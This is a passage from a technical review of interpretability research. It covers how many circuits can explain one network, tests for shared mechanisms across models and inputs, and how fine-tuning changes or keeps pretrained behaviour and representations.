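Internal evidence also has the opposite problem, because one network may fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did.

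They then read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates and kept every reading that fitted the activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. Both readings can be kept if they also fit the next layer.

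Interchange interventions did not show which algorithm a network used to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms and searched the network for places where swapping activations always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found such places for both, with 159 ways in total of mapping the algorithms onto the neurons. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

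*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers cannot identify a unique circuit by choosing the simplest explanation, because many incompatible circuits remain after they select for both accuracy and small size. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, and later evidence suggests that the problem persists in a milder form. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search run on different inputs finds circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable. Yavuz tested two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Copying the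 activations of 12 neurons from the question about the main character usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of the 10 questions where it had changed for one model, 7 of 10 for a second and 7 of 8 for a third. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, but he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

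Analysis choices add to the uncertainty. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven such choices and reports that evidence about circuits does not hold up under changes a researcher could reasonably defend.

None of this contradicts the results on attention heads, because those claims are weaker. The claim that some set of three heads is enough allows for many such sets. In each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold, but this does not show what the heads in that pair compute.

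Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist may not need a unique explanation, as long as the chosen one predicts and helps control behaviour. This is reasonable for a stability claim if all the surviving explanations predict the same result under the stated changes. If they disagree, the researcher cannot rely on any of them until an experiment distinguishes between them.

### Comparing two mechanisms without naming either

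Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether two models work in the same way. The test doesn't require a description of either mechanism. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The test starts with variants of each model, made by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, so each variant should keep its model's mechanism. It then compares representations by measuring how well a linear transformation maps one network's activations onto the other's. If a model is always closer to its own variant than to the other model, the mechanisms probably differ, and the score is 0. If the other model is closer about half the time, the comparison doesn't distinguish the two models, and the score is 1.

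Sun and Toneva checked this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test clearly separated the two strategies and gave intermediate scores to different versions of the same one.

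They also applied it to completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, for unclear reasons. The earlier studies had also found that larger Pythia models use more components for the same procedure. Finding three heads in one model's circuit and two in another's is therefore weak evidence that the models use different algorithms.

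Researchers can run the test without naming the mechanism, but for pretrained models they need a circuit to know which components are safe to alter. If several circuits fit, the choice among them could affect the result. A linear comparison can also miss similarities between representations with a more complicated shape. Sun and Toneva prove bounds on the comparison's error, but these become loose if an explanation is so general that very different networks implement it.

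The same comparison could in principle test whether fine-tuning has preserved a mechanism, if applied to the original model and the fine-tuned one, but Sun and Toneva did not try this. A high score would support the claim that the mechanism stayed stable for the inputs used in the comparison. It could not guarantee that the two models would respond alike to the next round of training, as the two small networks with weights u and v show.

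## Whether one mechanism serves a whole task and predicts behaviour on new inputs

A model can also use different mechanisms for different inputs, even though its weights stay the same. A network that adds two-digit numbers might use some components only for sums with a carry. A mechanism found on familiar inputs is therefore a reliable guide to new ones only if the network processes both in the same way.

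### Finding a circuit on some prompts and testing it on others

To find a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections through which one component reads another's output. For each prompt, they write a second version that lacks the clue to the answer. They estimate how much the answer changes if one edge carries the signal from the second version while the rest of the network runs as before. They average this effect over the prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects, for example the top 5%.

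Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour these edges reproduce when all the others carry signals from the second version. Let m be the average difference between the model's score for the right answer and its score for a wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(no edges)) / (m(full model) − m(no edges)).

If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with no edges and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and it can be negative if the circuit does worse than the model with no edges.

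Faithfulness is an average over prompts, so a high value does not show that the prompts share a mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They searched for circuits on addition, on questions about which object is in which box, and on an equal mixture of the two.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
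|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless for each other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both. It is largely a union of the two, since only 2% of its edges appear in neither. The search does not always combine mechanisms this way. With a cruder method of scoring edges, the circuit it found on the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on box questions.

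### Circuits for variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether a single task can also involve several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: addition, box questions, completing a sentence with the right name, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants differed in wording, number of items or kind of label, but the rule for the answer stayed the same.

They found a circuit for each variant, always with 5% of the edges, and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit from another variant was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants, counting pairs in each of the three models separately.

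| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Box questions | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each pair allows two transfers, so 100 of 272 transfers failed. But box questions make up 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

One-way transfer was the most common outcome. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions about lists of eight objects, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuit found on questions about the eighth object scored 0.93 on those questions and also worked well on questions about the first.

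Replacing names with labels such as "Person X" broke transfer in both directions in all three models, the most consistent two-way failure. Some other failures were narrow. In one of the seven two-way cases, a circuit fell short by 0.059, just over the threshold of 0.053.

The circuits' edges overlapped only partly. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way, so overlap does not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. Two random circuits of this size would have an overlap of 0.026. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, so most of the difference between variants' circuits also appears when the variant stays the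 same.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them and finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs with two-way failures, at least 87% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. They treat the groups only as hypotheses about mechanisms.

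### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the pretraining data. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D. The researchers divided the tokens into four frequency bands and added a control condition that mixed them. They ran the circuit search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

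Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, but the average gap was only 0.013 to 0.032. The search was noisy, since even circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.39 in the largest model.

To test whether the differences affected what the circuits did, the researchers took the edges found in only one condition's circuits and added them to the edges that all conditions shared. The added edges raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas edges serving a condition-specific mechanism should have helped mainly on that condition. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges that most conditions shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that internal representations from one condition could replace those from another.

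To check these tests, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests found a difference in six networks where switching off components had already shown that the rules used different parts. So the negative result for frequency probably doesn't mean that the tests are unable to detect differences. The tests could still have missed mechanisms that differ within a component or between token positions, because the circuits record only connections between whole components.

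### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they varied different things. Copying rare and common tokens may require the same computation, while finding the eighth object in a list may require a different computation from finding the first. The remaining disagreement depends on how much one can conclude from a failed transfer.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the two rarer token bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rare tokens kept more edges, and not to an additional mechanism for rare tokens, as a transfer test alone would suggest. Rai and colleagues rule out size differences in their own comparisons by giving every circuit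 5% of the edges, but that may be enough for an easy variant and too few for a hard one. They treat a transfer failure as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms only if it occurs in both directions, which happens in about 5% of the pairs.

Their threshold for failure also accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the search. Two searches on the same variant can select quite different edges, and the researchers did not measure how often a second circuit for the same variant would fail the transfer test. Running several searches per variant would show this. An interchange intervention between names and letters would test more directly whether the two variants use the same internal signals.

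How researchers run a circuit can also affect its score. Some keep every outgoing edge of a chosen component, while others keep only the chosen edges. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing edge raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Two circuits are therefore useful evidence of two mechanisms only if they differ by more than repeated searches do, fail in both directions when run with only their chosen edges, and carry signals that cannot replace each other.

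### Circuit stability and generalisation

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scores every edge by how much the model's error changes when that edge is removed, and calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. This avoids choosing a cutoff for edges. To compare two subtasks, he ranks the edges by importance in each and computes the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model is circuit stable at level ε if the average correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

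Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers (one to eight) and computed soft circuits for the language model Gemma-2-2b. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers turns one kind into the other.

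The model was usually more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20%. If this means percentage points, then in those cases the model gives the right answer in one order and a wrong one in the other for at least about a fifth of the pairs. But the number of groups depends on the cutoff, and at 0.4 all 64 subtasks formed a single group, which suggests that the model relies on some of the same components for all of them.

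A second test used phi-1.5 on true-or-false expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value does not change its value. But the model's soft circuits differed significantly with and without parentheses, and adding them reduced its accuracy by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value, so a model should process the two forms differently. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy changed less. High stability is therefore desirable only where the task calls for the same computation.

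Sun found a correlation between internal differences and errors in a few models and tasks, which doesn't show that the unstable circuits caused the errors. His measure also counts two soft circuits as different if they carry out the same procedure with different edges, so low stability cannot show that the algorithm has changed. He considers counting them as different reasonable because a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex than necessary.

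### Predicting correct answers on shifted inputs

Comparisons between circuits describe groups of prompts, but a user may want to know whether the model is right about one new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a mechanism known from familiar prompts helps predict this.

They started from mechanisms that earlier research had proposed. For example, to decide whether an item costs between $3 and $8, a model could compute one variable for whether the price is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound, then answer yes if both are true. They located such variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with distributed alignment search. This method looks for directions in the activations along which swapping the signal between two prompts changes the answer as the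 proposed mechanism predicts.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to check whether the known mechanism produced the answer to a new prompt. It copies activations from the new prompt into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer predicted by the description of the mechanism.

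Suppose the task is to name a city's country, and the model answers "Peru" for Lima. If inserting the model's internal signal for Lima's country into a prompt about Paris also produces "Peru", the original answer probably came through the usual mechanism. If it doesn't, something else in the Lima prompt may have contributed. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer to the Lima prompt.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps once the variable has been found. It trains a linear probe on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, then scores a new prompt by the probe's confidence in the most likely value. Confidence is low if the activations lie between two values, and Huang and colleagues expected it to be low for activations unlike any the probe has seen.

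They compared both methods with confidence scores, which use the probability the model assigns to its own output, and with correctness probes, which learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some probes read the last token of the prompt, a common choice made without regard to where the mechanism is, and others read the variable.

The five tasks were answering price questions, completing a sentence with the right name, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and withholding knowledge of the *Harry Potter* books when told to. Each task had two shifts, such as typos, another language or a rephrased instruction, that made the model less accurate without changing the rule for the right answer. In the name task, rephrasing reduced accuracy from 98% to 71%.

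The table gives each method's AUC-ROC on familiar prompts and after one shift. AUC-ROC is the probability that a method scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and shift | Best confidence score | Probe at last token | Probe on variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
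| Countries, examples only from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| *Harry Potter*, rephrased prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, probes that did not use the mechanism sometimes did as well as any other method. After the shifts, counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten cases, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of the earlier methods. Value probing was generally weaker than the other methods that used the variable.

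In the last two rows, the variable lies at the last token, so both probes read the same position and their scores fall together. Reading the right position therefore did not always prevent a drop. A correctness probe learns which activations accompany errors in the training data, and this relation can change with the inputs. Counterfactual simulation tests whether the signal still produces the answer.

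Its advantage over confidence scores was larger when the shift reduced performance more. In the country task, Huang and colleagues included two example cities from the same country in the prompt and varied the country.

| Country of the example cities | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| India | 85% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
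| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.74 | 0.93 |

### What a known mechanism can predict

These results support using a mechanism found on familiar inputs to predict where a regularity will hold on new ones. For example, suppose the two-digit addition network follows the digit rule, but a tester believes it adds correctly and has found its signal for the total of the tens digits. For 47 + 55 this total is 9. If the tester inserts that signal into 17 + 25, where the units produce a carry, correct addition would give 102, but the digit rule gives 002. If the tester inserts it into 12 + 31, which has no carry, both give 093.

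About 42% of the inputs the network gets right have a carry from the units, so a tens total of 9 passes about 58% of the swaps and every other total passes them all. The low score applies to all 450 inputs the network gets wrong, but also to 550 it gets right, such as 44 + 55. The tester could therefore use it to choose which sums to check, but not to identify which are wrong. If the familiar inputs had included no carries from the units, every swap would have succeeded and the tester would have missed all the errors.

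The method also needs a description of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues found that a partial description can be enough, but on the exam questions the causal methods did no better overall than confidence scores. They suggest this is because questions on law and algebra have little in common except the multiple-choice format.

A variable that strongly affects the answer may still be a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct. Some signals in early layers did well on the swap tests but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. The search also assumes that the variable lies along straight directions in the activations, which is not true of all representations.

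Most of the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. Each prediction by counterfactual simulation requires many runs, so Huang and colleagues did not use the method on a 70-billion-parameter model. They also chose shifts they knew would reduce accuracy.

A claim that a regularity is stable requires a limit on how often it fails, which a high AUC-ROC does not provide. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the scores measure how well a method ranks answers, not how many errors to expect in use. A tester could use the ranking to decide which answers to check first, but would need a separate sample with known answers to estimate how often the regularity fails. The predictions apply only while the weights stay fixed.

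## What fine-tuning changes in pretrained behaviour and representations

Fine-tuning can break a pretrained regularity in a model's output, representations or mechanism, but not always in all three. Early experiments suggested that fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's internal abilities in place and changes how the model uses them to produce its output. Later work measured how long those abilities last.

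### A small change on top of an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with about three million weights on strings of letters. One task was to count how often a given letter occurs in the last 40 positions. In one version of the pretraining data, 99.9% of the questions were about the letter a and 0.1% were about the letter b. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b, using strings in which b always occurred one more time than a.

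A model can answer these questions by counting b, or by counting a, as it learned to do in pretraining, and adding 1. The second method is a shortcut that fails on strings without the artificial relation between the two counts. The fine-tuned model counted b well only on strings with that relation, and its accuracy at counting a fell quickly. Someone who tested only its outputs would have concluded that it had lost the ability to count a.

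Two tests inside the network, however, suggested that fine-tuning had not erased the ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues first used pruning, which deletes weights or neurons from a network, to search for the neurons whose deletion most improved the fine-tuned model's counting of a's. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its performance on this task, and accuracy on b fell correspondingly. They also trained a linear probe on the output of each block of the network to predict the number of a's. In most cases the probe predicted it about as well as in the pretrained model.

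They call the changed part a wrapper, meaning a small, localised transformation on top of an ability that remains intact. In this example the wrapper amounts to "add 1". The result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and was clearest when the fine-tuning rate was a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At a tenth of that rate, the probe's accuracy dropped if b had been rare in pretraining.

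A probe can read information that the network no longer uses, so the researchers also tested behaviour. In reverse fine-tuning, they trained the fine-tuned model on the original task again and measured how quickly it recovered. The model counted a accurately after 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been reasonably common in pretraining, but took about 3,000 steps if b had been rare. A comparison model, pretrained to count b instead of a, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The old ability therefore sped up learning considerably when b had been common, but only by about a third when b had been rare, which is where the researchers found the wrapper.

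### The same circuit with more components

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They compared it with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which property belongs to which thing in a text. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". One of the fine-tuned versions, Goat-7B, used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

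They searched Llama-7B for the attention heads that matter most for this task and found a circuit of 72. They then tested these heads in each fine-tuned model by fixing all other heads at their average output. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
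| Llama-7B | not fine-tuned | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size were at most 1% accurate. Arithmetic training improved entity tracking although the training data contained no boxes. The original circuit alone did better inside the arithmetic-tuned models than the full Llama-7B had done before fine-tuning.

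The heads also did the same job in all four models. They passed along where the box in question appeared in the text, and the last group used this position to find the object. To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied activations of circuit components from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy. They attribute most of the gain to better handling of the positional information.

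When the researchers repeated the search in the two arithmetic-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. This is good evidence that the old circuit survived fine-tuning, though it did not stay the same. The search covered only attention heads and kept every other kind of layer intact, so it could not detect changes in those layers.

### Deleting half the rules of a grammar

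Both studies looked inside models mainly at the end of fine-tuning, so they leave open how long the inherited parts would have lasted. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed a model for up to ten million fine-tuning steps, ten times as many as in its pretraining.

The model learned an artificial grammar with 24 symbols. One symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, each of these expands into another pair, and after four levels there is a sequence of 16 visible tokens. At every level, each symbol has six possible expansions, with one chosen at random. A symbol P might appear as ab, cd, ef, gh, ij or kl. These six pairs are synonyms, since they all stand for P. No pair belongs to two symbols, so every valid sequence can be parsed in only one way.

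After pretraining the network on this grammar, the researchers deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol, so P could appear only as ab, cd or ef. This reduced the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to about 344 million. They then fine-tuned the network on sequences from the reduced grammar. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules and did not explicitly penalise the deleted ones.

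The pretrained network had two regularities that this change could affect. When writing, it used all six expansions of a symbol about equally often. When reading, it treated them as interchangeable, so replacing ab with gh earlier in a sequence had almost no effect on its prediction of what came next. The fine-tuning data contradict the first regularity but provide no evidence about the second, because gh never occurs in them.

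The generation probe tests the first regularity. The network generates 8,192 sequences, and a program parses them with the original grammar and calculates the share of expansions at each level that use a deleted rule. This share is 1/2 before fine-tuning.

The representation probe tests the second. The researchers take a sequence from the reduced grammar, replace one expansion with a deleted synonym and change nothing else. They compare the network's activations on the two sequences at the position from which it predicts the last token. The score is close to 1 if the activations are almost the same. For reference, they also measure the score when they replace the symbol itself with a different one. The probe's score should approach this reference score if the network no longer treats the deleted expansion as a synonym.

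The share of deleted rules in the network's output fell quickly from 1/2 to nearly 0 at every level. The representation score stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it started to fall. A linear probe gave the same result. The researchers trained it to read a symbol from activations on kept expansions only, then tested it on deleted ones. The probe could succeed on deleted expansions only if the network encoded them the same way as kept ones.

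Luo and colleagues confirmed from prediction errors that the network still relied on the old representations. They built sequences in which the context used deleted rules but the last token followed from kept ones. For a long time the network predicted that token almost as well as possible, so it could still interpret the deleted rules after it had stopped generating sequences with them. Its predictions on these sequences got worse at about the same time as the representation score fell.

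### A steady gradient and accumulated noise

The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, which reveals their causes. Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimisation algorithm that rescales each weight update so that its size is roughly the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about η·t in t steps. If the direction is random at each step, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance is only η·√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

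d/η under a steady gradient, and (d/η)² under noise.

Suppose a weight has to move by 0.01 before anything changes. At a learning rate of 0.0001, this takes 100 steps under a steady gradient and 10,000 under noise. Cutting the learning rate to a third makes the change take 3 times as long under a steady gradient (300 steps) and 9 times as long under noise (90,000 steps).

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates, each about three times the next. The curves for the generation of deleted rules coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate, as expected if a steady gradient drives the change. The curves for the representation score coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, as expected if noise drives it. Late in training, the distance between the weights and their pretrained values also grew in proportion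 to the square root of the number of steps.

Ordinary training keeps pushing down the probability of deleted rules, and this pressure might also have caused the slow decline in the representations. To test this, the researchers changed the loss function to ignore any wrong token once its predicted probability was low enough. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representation score declined exactly as before. Variation between batches of training data was enough to cause the decline.

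A developer who cuts the learning rate to a third and trains three times as long moves the weights equally far in the intended direction, but the random movement is only about 58% as large, because it is (η/3)·√(3t) instead of η·√t. If the scaling holds, training then takes up only a third of the time for which the old representations last.

The fast phase is harder to explain in full. Rules disappeared in order from the lowest level to the top, with a delay that grew by a factor of about √3 per level when three expansions remained. Luo and colleagues derive this factor from the size of the first gradient step, which is proportional to the difference between the old and new predictions. This difference is smaller for higher levels because more possible expansions lie between the rule and the visible tokens.

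Strictly, their argument is justified only for the lowest level. They trained a simplified version of the network with fixed features, and it suppressed the lowest-level rules as fast as the real network but the higher-level rules more slowly. The real network's features must therefore adapt somewhat even in the fast phase, although it still encodes synonyms in the same way.

### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

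If random movement away from the pretrained weights destroys the representations, limiting that movement should protect them. Luo and colleagues tested this by moving every weight a small fraction ηλ of the way back to its pretrained value at each step, where λ is the strength of the pull. With a strong enough pull, the linear probe could still recover the deleted expansions with nearly perfect accuracy at the end of the run. A weak pull only delayed the loss of the representations. In both cases the network stopped producing the deleted expansions as quickly as it did without the pull, because this requires only a small change in the weights.

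Weight decay, which many developers use by default, has the same form but pulls every weight toward zero, so it moves the weights away from their pretrained values over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this takes 100,000 steps. Weight decay destroys the representations first if noise would take longer than that to do so, and otherwise makes little difference.

Two developers who fine-tune the same model on the same data for the same number of steps can get models with nearly identical outputs but different representations. Researchers who claim that a regularity is stable therefore have to report the number of steps, the learning rate and any regularisation as well as the dataset.

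All these results concern fine-tuning data that narrow the grammar. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced all the rules at one level with new ones, the network's error first settled near that of a network that cannot use that level or any above it. The network then relearned the levels one at a time, much more slowly than it made this first adjustment. They caution that this experiment measured how well the network adapted to the new rules, not whether it had lost the old representations.

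### From an artificial grammar to English and French

To test natural language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English only. The share of French sentences in its output dropped well before step 100.

One study compared a model's representations of sentences with those of the same sentences with their words shuffled, which should differ if the model can read the language. During fine-tuning on English, the representations of normal and shuffled French sentences became much more similar after about step 100. The model initially predicted English sentences from French context well, and this ability declined later than its ability to write French. The same pattern appeared when the model was fine-tuned on French instead, and in a model trained on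 English and Turkish, which share less grammar than English and French.

The order of events therefore matched the grammar experiment, but the gap was much shorter. The model started to lose its French after about 100 steps, so the delay offers little protection in an ordinary fine-tuning run of several thousand. The cause is also less certain. Weight decay cannot explain the early loss, since it would take about 170,000 steps to act at the settings used, and runs without it gave the same pattern. But the researchers varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiments, so they did not test whether noise caused the loss here. They also used only one fine-tuning run per language.

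They also fine-tuned two existing code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files with uniform formatting, such as four-space indentation. They report a similar separation between the two timescales in only some cases.

### Activations that change early

A study of larger models seems to show the opposite order. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with one to seven billion parameters on examples of helpful replies, harmless replies or a mixture. At each checkpoint they ran 750 prompts through the model and treated the activations at the last token of each prompt as a cloud of points.

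Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. It connects all points within a certain distance of each other, increases this distance step by step, and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and close. The shape changed fastest at the start of training and then settled. In Gemma-3-1B, the change was fastest at about step 20. The three models without earlier instruction tuning refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout.

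The two studies are compatible because they measure different properties. Doubling every activation, for example, would double the distances between activations, but synonyms would still have identical representations, and a suitably rescaled probe could recover the same information as before. Luo and colleagues call representations intact when this relation between synonyms still holds, even if the activations have changed.

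Refusal is also a coarse measure of behaviour. Malhotra and colleagues found that the models' next-token probabilities did change during fine-tuning, and that the shape of the activation cloud changed fastest at about the same time or slightly earlier. A large change in activations early in fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that any particular pretrained regularity has broken.

### Circuits that stay and circuits that move

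Continued training on similar data can leave a circuit in place. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, examined a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and then for 8,000 more on another collection, OpenWebText. Xu looked for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time.

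Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it gave this position at least 50 times as much attention as an average position. Exactly the same five heads passed this threshold at the end of the first and second phases, and their selectivity hardly changed in between.

This persistence is informative because the task does not determine which components perform it. In the same paper, six smaller models trained from different random starts used different sets of heads to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. So chance in early training seems to affect which heads perform a task, and later training then keeps them in that role. However, Xu points out that both collections are English web text, the second phase was short, and the model was already well trained when the data changed. The comparison also tracked where the heads attended, which is weaker evidence than removing them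 after the switch and measuring the effect.

Changing how a model generates text has larger effects. Most language models are autoregressive, so they write from left to right and use only earlier tokens. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using text on both sides. Developers can convert an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model by further training. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with their converted versions, Dream and DiffuLLaMA respectively.

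The comparison uses the 1,000 connections that contributed most to the right answer for each model and task. Overlap is the number of connections found in both versions divided by the number found in at least one. Depth is the average layer where the important computation takes place, weighted by its contribution.

| Task | Model before conversion | Overlap | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
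| Completing a sentence with the right name | Qwen | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Naming a later year than the one given | Qwen | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown) | Qwen | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | Qwen | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

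The model can find the answer in the preceding text in the first two tasks, but the last two require it to satisfy a constraint on the whole sequence. In those last two tasks, the important computation moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both models. The researchers conclude that conversion preserves inherited computation where it suits the new way of generating text and reorganises it elsewhere.

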